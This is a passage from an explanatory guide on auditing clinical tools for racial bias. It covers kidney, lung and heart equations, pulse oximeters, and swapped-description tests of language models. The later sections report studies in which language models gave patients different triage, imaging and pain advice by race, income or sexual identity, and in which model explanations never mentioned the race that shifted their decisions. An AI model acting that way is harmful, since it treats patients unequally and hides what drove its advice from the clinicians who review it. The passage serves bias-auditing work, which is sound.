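| Lung function equation | Body proportions and conditions that affect lung growth | Sitting height, or the patient's own earlier results |
| Heart risk score | Living conditions and access to care | Neighbourhood deprivation, insurance and income |

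Where a direct measure exists, the auditor can collect it from a sample of patients and check the tool's errors against it, between and within racial groups.

### The kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. It is about 120 in young adults, and a rate that stays below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR means injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, so laboratories usually calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) from creatinine.

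Creatinine rises when the kidneys filter less, but it is also higher in people with more muscle. The National Kidney Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions About GFR Estimates* explains that equations for estimating glomerular filtration rate (GFR) use characteristics such as age, sex and race as stand-ins for how much creatinine a person produces. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* attributes the inclusion of race to earlier studies that had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that some of those studies had few Black participants.

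An equation introduced in 1999 multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.21. Its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI, used 1.159. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, QxMD's *eGFR using CKD-EPI (2021 update)* gives the 2009 version as:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁹ × 0.993ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.159 (if Black)

In 2021, the developers re-estimated the whole equation without race. NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, a guide from the US government's kidney research institute, gives the new version:

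eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)⁻¹·²⁰⁰ × 0.9938ᵃᵍᵉ

The table applies both equations to invented 60-year-old men.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009, recorded as Black | 2009, not recorded as Black | 2021, any race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 62.8 | 54.2 | 57.5 |
| 3.3 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 |
| 3.5 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19.2 |

Under the new equation, the eGFR of a Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 falls from just above the threshold for chronic kidney disease to just below it. With a creatinine of 3.5, his eGFR falls to 20, the level at which US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant. A White man's eGFR rises instead, so with a creatinine of 3.3 he qualified to start building up waiting time under the old equation but does not yet qualify under the new one.

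The 2021 equation still has errors that differ by race. NIDDK states that, on average, it underestimates GFR by about 4% in Black people and overestimates it by about 4% in everyone else. Errors for individuals are much larger. The National Kidney Foundation notes that only 80% to 90% of estimates fall within 30% of the measured rate, or between 14 and 26 for a true GFR of 20.

Studies disagree about the size and direction of the bias. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that creatinine equations with a race term tended to overestimate GFR in Black people. In one of its studies, using the 2009 equation without the race multiplier produced the largest underestimate. *CYSTATIN C* reports that Europe's federation of clinical laboratories nevertheless supports this approach, partly because Black people make up a smaller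 share of the population there. The article also notes that the 2009 equation is more accurate than the 2021 one for people who are not Black.

Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine avoids much of this problem. Suppose two 60-year-old Black men both have a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, but one has more muscle. His cystatin C is 2.3 mg/L and the other man's is 3.0. The combined equation gives them eGFRs of 22.4 and 18.2. An equation based on creatinine and race alone would give both men the same result. Cystatin C also depends on things other than kidney function, so it isn't a perfect standard. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* recommends using both markers when possible. An auditor should give priority to patients near a decision threshold.

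The choice of equation also affects research on disparities. NIDDK warns that the 2021 creatinine equation appears to understate racial differences in the risk of kidney failure or death. It gives Black patients lower eGFRs than the old equation did, so Black patients with a given eGFR now have healthier kidneys, on average, than those who had that eGFR before.

### Effects on diagnosis and transplants

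The new equation has had little effect on some decisions. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The new equation modestly raised the estimated prevalence of kidney disease among people of African ancestry but barely changed estimates of heart risk. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, a study of 300 Black patients, found a minimal effect on the dosing of diabetes drugs and on who could take them.

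Removing race adjustment from the equation used in chronic kidney disease care did not change how often doctors in Stanford's hospital system referred Black patients to kidney specialists. The study's senior author, Sherri Rose, said in Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* that changing the equation is "insufficient to tackle social factors and structural inequities."

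The effect on transplants was larger, because waiting time helps determine who receives a kidney. In 2022, the US transplant network banned race-based eGFR for new candidates. From January 5, 2023, hospitals also had to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed, as HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains.

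HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports a study of this policy by Khazanchi and colleagues. The 21,119 candidates who received corrections gained a median of 1.7 years. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, but did not change significantly among other candidates. The rate then declined slowly at the same pace in both groups, so the decline is not evidence that the benefit was wearing off. The study compared periods before and after the policy, so other changes in early 2023 could have contributed.

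Only 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction, according to an analysis reported by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Some people learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier test to use. Others have lost their earlier test results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 104 of 274 eligible Black candidates lacked the necessary laboratory records, and only 109 regained waiting time. Because the correction depended on how complete a patient's records were, an auditor should compare completeness by hospital and insurance.

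Race also affected how transplant centres rated donated kidneys. Until 2024, the Kidney Donor Profile Index, which ranks kidneys by how long they are likely to work, gave higher (worse) scores to those from Black donors. The table shows how many kidneys surgeons transplanted from Black donors, using figures from *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*.

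| Index score | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 296 of 300 (98.7%) | 680 of 711 (95.6%) |
| 21–34% | 446 of 478 (93.3%) | 415 of 452 (91.8%) |
| 35–85% | 1,534 of 1,943 (78.9%) | 1,405 of 1,935 (72.6%) |
| 86–100% | 562 of 1,519 (37.0%) | 265 of 770 (34.4%) |
| All | 2,838 of 4,240 (66.9%) | 2,765 of 3,868 (71.5%) |

The rate of use fell in every score band but rose overall, because the new index moved many kidneys into better bands. An auditor who compared only kidneys with similar scores would have concluded that the change did harm. Not all of the increase was due to removing race, since use of kidneys from other donors also rose, by 2 percentage points, and the revised index dropped hepatitis C status as a factor too.

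### Lung function equations

A lung function test compares how much air a patient can blow out with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also used race, and commonly set the expected amount 10% to 15% lower for Black patients. A Black patient's result could therefore be lower than a White patient's and still count as normal. If poverty, air pollution or childhood illness had reduced the lung function of Black people in the reference sample, the equations counted that damage as normal.

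A 2024 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cited by the health-records magazine For The Record, estimated that switching to race-neutral equations in the US could change whether 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing. One category, impairment without blocked airways, would become 141% more common among Black people and less common among White people.

A diagnosis can lead to treatment or disability payments, but it can also disqualify someone from a job. The study estimated that the new equations could change eligibility for certain occupations for 2.28 million people and disability compensation for 413,000 military veterans. A Black veteran might receive more money, while a Black applicant to a fire department might fail a breathing test they would have passed under the old equation.

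The two sets of equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them. An auditor should check whether patients with the same result have similar breathlessness, exercise capacity and survival, and examine each use of the test separately.

### Heart risk scores

Race often shifted heart risk scores in the opposite direction. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes a calculator that estimated a higher ten-year risk for Black patients than for other patients with the same risk factors. This may have led doctors to prescribe more statins to Black patients. Depending on their true risk, these patients could have gained protection or taken a drug they didn't need.

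PREVENT, the race-free replacement discussed earlier, predicts lower risks for most people. Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* that 14.3 million fewer US adults would receive or qualify for statins if treatment thresholds stayed the same. The changes would affect a larger share of Black adults than of White adults. Most of this reduction comes from PREVENT's newer data and different inputs, not from removing race.

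PREVENT underestimated risk for Black patients in Northern California, so some of them could miss useful treatment. It has an optional input for neighbourhood deprivation, which is a more direct measure of one of the things race stood in for. An auditor could test whether using this input reduces the error.

### How far hospitals have removed race

KFF's review *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) finds that in recent years more specialties and hospitals have abandoned tools that use race. But McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) notes that progress is uneven, even for the kidney equation.

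Local projects show the same pattern. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to stop using race in four tools. Since they adopted the new kidney equation, 721 patients have moved onto or up the transplant list, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. In its first two years, a New York City coalition called CERCA removed race from one of its three priority algorithms across seven health systems. In 2026, the National Kidney Foundation was still urging clinicians to use the race-free equation when choosing drug doses.

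An auditor therefore can't assume that a hospital uses the current version of an equation. One patient's record may contain results from two versions, and a switch between them can look like a sudden change in the patient's health. The auditor should recalculate old results with the current equation before comparing them over time.

### Pulse oximeters: race or skin tone?

An auditor has to decide whether to compare a pulse oximeter's errors by race or by skin tone, even though the device doesn't take race as an input. The device shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates oxygen from how much of each the blood absorbs. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light and can distort the reading.

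In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels in blood samples. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. Patients with low true levels could have gone without extra oxygen because their readings looked acceptable.

Race is a poor measure of skin pigment. In a hypothetical example, an oximeter misses low oxygen in 12% of readings from people with dark skin and 4% of readings from everyone else, and neither rate varies by race.

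| Invented example | Share with dark skin | Readings that miss low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 70% | 9.6% |
| Asian patients | 20% | 5.6% |
| White patients | 2% | 4.2% |

The gap in the oximeter's error rate is 5.4 percentage points between Black and White patients, but 8 points by skin tone. The oximeter seems to work fairly well for Asian patients as a group, but its error rate for those with dark skin is 12%, the same as for Black patients with dark skin.

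Skin tone scales have problems too. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and was designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. The Monk scale has ten shades and covers dark skin in more detail, but two observers may choose different shades, especially in poor light. An instrument avoids that disagreement by measuring lightness (*L*\*) and yellowness (*b*\*) to calculate the individual typology angle:

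angle = arctan((*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*) × 180 / π

At a yellowness of 15, skin with a lightness of 65 has an angle of 45°, and skin with a lightness of 35 has an angle of −45°. The result also depends on where on the body staff measure, because palms are often lighter than the backs of hands.

In its January 2025 draft, the FDA favours skin tone as the attribute to test. It uses both the Monk scale and the angle to measure skin tone, and asks manufacturers to test oximeters on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. Its 2013 guidance asked for at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. The draft's recommendations are not binding, and testing new devices would not show how well the oximeters already on a hospital's wards work.

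A hospital can check its oximeters by measuring skin tone in patients who already need arterial blood samples. It should also compare the results by race, because nurses may respond differently to the same reading. Sjoding and colleagues could find the problem in existing hospital data because most old records contain race, though not skin tone.

### The dispute over race-free models

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones argued in a 2020 article that many race-adjusted formulas direct attention or resources towards White patients. They wanted developers to show that a plausible cause justified each adjustment. The kidney and lung equations support their concern, because both could make Black patients' organs look healthier. Including race in the heart calculator, however, raised Black patients' predicted risk and made treatment more likely.

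The economist Charles Manski replies in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* that dropping any useful predictor can only make decisions worse. He argues that a prediction needs a reliable association but not a known cause. For example, doctors use a family history of breast cancer to assess risk without knowing how much of that risk comes from genes and how much from a shared environment.

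An invented example illustrates his argument and shows that leaving race out of a model can harm patients of any race. Two groups of 500 patients look identical apart from race, but 6% of group A and 14% of group B will have a heart attack. A drug does more good than harm if a patient's risk is above 8%. A model that includes race recommends the drug only to group B. A model without race estimates everyone's risk at 10%, so group A also takes a drug that does them more harm than good. If the drug were worthwhile only above 12%, the model without race would recommend it to nobody, and group B would miss a drug that would benefit them.

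The mathematics is sound, but it depends on several assumptions. The model has to predict the right outcome accurately, and clinicians have to use its predictions to do what is best for each patient. One patient's treatment also must not affect another's, as it does on a transplant list. Finally, a patient's recorded race has to mean the same in the clinic as in the study, and often it doesn't.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) give another reason to keep race in some models. Using data on 77,836 adults in the southern US, they found that a reported family history predicted bowel cancer better for White participants than for Black participants. A model without race underestimated risk for Black participants. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group that might be offered screening. Better family histories would be preferable, but a hospital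 can't quickly reconstruct them for every patient. Khor and colleagues likewise found that a model of bowel cancer recurrence underestimated risk for some Black patients when it left out race.

The gain from using race may still be small. Coots and colleagues (2025), whose framework Anderson and colleagues build on, compared models with and without race for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Leaving out race made the predictions less accurate, but most patients would have received the same recommendation. Those whose recommendation would have changed were usually close to the treatment threshold, where the benefits and harms of treatment nearly balance. In the invented example, a patient whose true risk is 7.9% loses almost nothing by taking a drug that is worthwhile above 8%.

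This reasoning works for thresholds that balance benefit against harm, but not for every cut-off. A patient with an eGFR of 20.1 is almost as ill as one with 20, yet only the second builds up waiting time. A small error in the formula can then deprive someone of months or years of waiting time.

Anderson and colleagues tested the argument with UTICalc, the calculator for urinary tract infections in young children. The version with race estimated a lower risk for Black children, so it recommended urine tests by catheter for fewer of them. The race-free version narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black children and others from 44 to 14 percentage points.

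| Recommendation after the change | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Test, where the old version said no | 27 | 8 |
| No test, where the old version said yes | 7 | 35 |
| Unchanged | 78 | 137 |

Equalising sensitivity changed more than a quarter of the recommendations, but average expected utility, a score for how good the likely results are, stayed at 0.95. The difference in utility between racial groups did not change significantly either, so Anderson and colleagues conclude that the adjustment did not make outcomes fairer.

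The study is weak evidence that removing race makes no difference to patients. The researchers calculated utility from medical bills, so a missed infection counted mainly as the cost of another visit and antibiotics, not as pain or possible kidney damage. They also set the utility scale so that testing and not testing were equally good at a risk of 2%, which makes changes near that threshold look small. With only 292 children, the study could have missed a real difference in outcomes. The new version also added two inputs, previous infections and the duration of fever, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing race.

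Removing race is most justified when it stands in for a measurement that staff could take, such as cystatin C, or when including it lowers the standard for what counts as healthy. Keeping race is easier to justify when the outcome is well measured, no direct substitute is available and a race-free model would miss people who need care. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model. It also notes that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients, so hospitals know less about the effects on other groups.

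Manski expects race to become unnecessary as a predictor once doctors can observe patients' DNA and environments directly. Even then, hospitals would need recorded race to test their tools. Researchers used it to measure the remaining error in the 2021 kidney equation, and transplant centres used it to find the candidates whose waiting time they had to correct. A hospital that removes race from a formula should keep it in the audit data, run the old and new versions on the same patients, and compare their errors in each racial group.

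## Testing language models by changing the patient's description

A language model receives a patient's description as text, so an auditor can change the patient's race, sex or age by editing a few words. In a swapped-description test, the auditor writes one case and makes copies that differ only in one of these attributes. For example, "a 47-year-old White male" becomes "a 47-year-old Black male". The auditor then gives each copy to the model many times and compares the advice. The repeats are necessary because language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

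Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes an early, large test in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test later in 2025 on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o.

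### What swapping can and cannot show

The patients in a swapped-description test differ only in the changed words, so a consistent difference in advice must come from those words. Real patient groups can also differ in age, illness and access to care. The auditor also doesn't need recorded race, and can test how a model treats a group even if the hospital has only a handful of patients from it.

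However, swapping details in a patient's description cannot reveal a failure that depends on how a disease appears in real patients. Suppose a model detects sepsis only when the patient has a fever. Changing the age from 40 to 85 in a case that mentions a fever would not change its answer, but it would miss real 85-year-olds who have sepsis without a fever. Comparing missed cases among real patients by age would reveal the problem, so an auditor needs both kinds of test.

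### The November 2026 pain audit

Studies have found that clinicians give patients from racial and ethnic minorities less pain treatment than White patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) looked for the same pattern in 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They used six emergency cases they had drafted with a language model and 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician.

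Each patient appeared as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. One version of each case stated race and sex, while another gave only a name, such as Jamal Washington (the Q-Pain cases also kept "he" or "she"). The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Young and Matthews compared each answer with the answer for a White man in the same case.

None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The table shows the Q-Pain results for one model from each of the six families. The last three columns give the largest difference between the White man and any of the other seven patients.

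| Model | White man given the high opioid dose | Pain rating, race and sex stated | Pain rating, name only | Opioid offers, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26% | +0.05 | +0.07 | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | −0.07 | +0.05 | −5.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | −0.09 | −0.09 | −6.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34% | −0.03 | +0.06 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 11% | +0.15 | +0.14 | −3.3 points |
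| Qwen3 235B | 36% | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.7 points |

Six differences were significant under a weaker correction applied separately within each model. In all six, a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioid offers than the White man.

The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. Across the models that answered the Q-Pain cases, the share of White men given the high dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

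The evidence is strong for pain ratings, where no difference in the Q-Pain cases exceeded 0.17 points. It is weaker for opioids, because a gap of about 16 percentage points remained possible in at least one Q-Pain comparison. Many models offered an opioid to almost every patient, so the cases may have been too clear-cut for bias to appear. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models were also small, cheap versions, and the larger versions may behave differently.

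### Whether stating race makes a model more careful

Young and Matthews had expected names to reveal more bias than labels. Developers train models to respond carefully to protected characteristics, so the word "Black" might trigger a caution that the name Jamal would not. But the names revealed no disadvantage for Black or Hispanic patients. Black patients' slightly higher pain ratings were a little more common when the case stated race. This fits the idea of trained caution, but the audit did not test that explanation. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that very explicit cues produced more bias than subtle ones, the opposite of what trained caution predicts.

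A test that uses names can also show no difference because the model doesn't connect the names with a race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess the race of users seeking advice on health, pay or the law. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of Black users when the prompt stated their race, but only 9% to 36% from typically Black names, depending on the list used, and 10% from African American dialect.

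Dialect can affect a model's advice even when the model does not identify the speaker as Black. OLMo-2 never identified dialect speakers as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. The dialect versions were also simpler to read, so the models may have been responding to sentence structure, but the effect on a patient who speaks that way would be the same.

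Tonneau and colleagues compared the direction of the gap between Black and White users across several cues. An auditor using only one cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

The pain audit did not test dialect, address or insurance. Testing these may reveal more, but the results would be harder to interpret because these details, like other proxy inputs, can also matter for care. For example, a patient without insurance may need a cheaper drug. Other tests suggest that social details deserve attention. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, one model recommended transfer to another hospital more often for uninsured patients. Young and Matthews cite a triage study in which mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history or drug use led to harmful changes in priority,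 while race, language and insurance did not.

### "Disparity Laundering": when models work in teams

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case, hoping that the copies will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also removes racial differences. They took 120 emergency cases from real records and made versions of each that differed only in the patient's race. Five copies of a model read the same version, and each chose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The copies exchanged answers twice, and a final step turned their answers into one decision. Pairing each of five models with each of four ways of exchanging answers gave 20 teams.

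Each team triaged all the cases three times, making 60 runs in total. In 57 runs, the Black versions received more urgent ratings on average than the White versions, and in the other three there was no gap. The direction was very consistent, although the runs were not independent because they all used the same 120 cases. The average gap for each team was small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 up by one level, which can mean a longer wait for another patient.

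Two common checks would have missed this. The first compares accuracy by race. In the 60 cases with a reference triage level, the average error differed by less than 0.05 of a level between the Black and White versions. The models tended to underestimate urgency, so a more urgent rating was often closer to the reference.

The second is to read the team's discussion of one patient. In one case, a man had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies gave the White version level 3. For the Black version, three copies chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after seeing the others' answers. Both discussions ended in agreement on a reasonable level, so a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason for concern. Wang and colleagues also had two of the models explain their answers, and none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned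 race.

Tests of single models revealed a racial gap. Swapping the patient's race changed 6% to 11% of triage levels, usually making them more urgent when the patient was described as Black. But these tests could not predict the size of the gap in a team of models. When each copy of a model received only the previous copy's answer, the gap grew from 0.033 to 0.064 for Qwen3 and shrank from 0.086 to 0.053 for Mistral. An auditor therefore has to run the whole team on each version of the patient's description and compare the final decisions.

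The results for sex were different. Qwen3 showed no gap when tested alone or in the team's final answers. During the discussion, however, the gap in imaging recommendations changed in ten cases, always in men's favour. This is weak evidence, because the researchers selected those cases after seeing the change, and the shift did not reach the final answers.

Telling the model to ignore race at the final step barely changed the racial gap, and telling every copy to set aside stereotypes widened it in 17 of the 20 teams. Removing race from the text that every copy reads closes the gap by design, provided nothing else in the text signals race. Removing it hardly changed accuracy in the arrangement where Wang and colleagues tested this.

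### Deciding which changes are errors

A patient's sex or age should often change medical advice, but race rarely should. A model can therefore be wrong to give the same advice for two descriptions that differ only in the patient's sex or age.

| Invented case | Change | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden pain low in the abdomen at age 25 | Woman who could be pregnant to man | Pregnancy test for the woman only |
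| New headache with a tender scalp | Age 75 to age 25 | Blood test for inflamed arteries at 75, but not routinely at 25 |
| Broken thigh bone | White to Black | Same pain relief |

The auditor should set the expected answers before running the model, because it is easy to find a medical reason for almost any difference afterwards. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that lists which direction of change is clinically defensible for each attribute and decision. For patients with limited English, for instance, the register accepts earlier follow-up but not later. For decisions about pain relief, it accepts no change based on insurance. The authors chose these directions themselves, so a hospital should have its own clinicians set them.

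An auditor can ask two clinicians to separately list the acceptable answers for each case and mark whether each swap in the patient's description should lead to more care, less care or no change. A third clinician settles disagreements, and the auditor then finalizes the list.

A model can treat groups unequally even when each of its answers is acceptable. If triage levels 2 and 3 are both reasonable, for example, it might always give level 2 to one racial group and level 3 to another. Auditors should therefore count differences within the acceptable range as well as answers outside it.

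Another language model is not a reliable substitute for the clinicians in judging these changes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model had to make a small, realistic change to an exam case that would justify a different answer. It changed a 24-year-old man to a woman. The study classed this change as invalid, but an automated judge gave it full marks for plausibility.

### Measuring ordinary variation

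Bellibatlu and colleagues gave one model the same 16 cases ten times each to measure how often its answers changed when the case stayed the same. Pairs of answers differed 8.7% of the time on average, from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. So if 9% of a model's answers change when the patient's race is swapped, race may have had no effect, because repeating an identical case can change as many.

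But a rate of change no higher than ordinary variation doesn't prove that a model is fair either. In this invented example, a model recommends an opioid in 50% of runs for the White version of every case and 40% for the Black version. Two runs of the White version will differ 50% of the time, and two runs of the Black version 48% of the time, an average of 49%. A White run and a Black run will differ 50% of the time. For a yes-or-no decision, the general rule is:

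share of swapped pairs that differ = average ordinary variation + (difference in probability)²

Here the rate of change is 0.49 + 0.10², or 0.50, so a serious gap of 10 percentage points adds only one point. Counting the changes in each direction reveals the gap. In 1,000 pairs, the model would give the opioid only to the White patient in about 300 and only to the Black patient in about 200. McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, would easily detect the difference.

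In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. The audit did not report how much the same decisions vary without a gender swap, so it is unclear how many of those changes were due to gender.

### Planning the test

Every case that still makes sense without the attribute being tested, such as race or sex, should have a version that omits it. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) starts from such a version and adds one phrase at a time. If a model recommends the high dose for 30% of patients with no stated race, 30% of White patients and 40% of Black patients, the auditor can tell that the label "Black" changed the advice. But the unlabelled version isn't necessarily neutral. Two of the three models that Tonneau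 and colleagues tested treated almost all unlabelled users as White.

Each attribute needs several cues, including at least two names per group. In the pain audit, the model Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but most of that difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. EQUITRIAGE tested for this problem by replacing a name with another from the same race and gender, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. Any consistent difference between those versions comes from the name itself.

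Adding cases is more useful than repeating a few cases many times. The pain audit had six cases. When each case counted as one observation, the smallest possible *p*-value was 3.1%, too high to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons. About 37,000 answers from paid services cost less than $15 in that audit, but clinicians' time to write and check cases is likely to cost far more.

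The cases also have to leave the model something to judge. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their answers. A test built on those cases would have shown no bias because the models were barely assessing pain.

The auditor should use the same model, settings and software as the hospital. When Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 through an online service instead of a compressed copy on their own computer, it recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often. Turning off random word choice can reduce ordinary variation, but the auditor should do so only if the hospital does too. If the hospital leaves it on, a shift in probability from 51% to 49% could turn every "yes" into a "no" in the test while making little difference in practice.

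Clinicians should check the cases before the test and review a sample of the changed answers afterwards. They should first see each answer without the patient's race, so they can judge the advice on the medical facts alone. The auditor can then reveal which version of the case produced each answer and ask whether the difference could have delayed treatment or caused harm.
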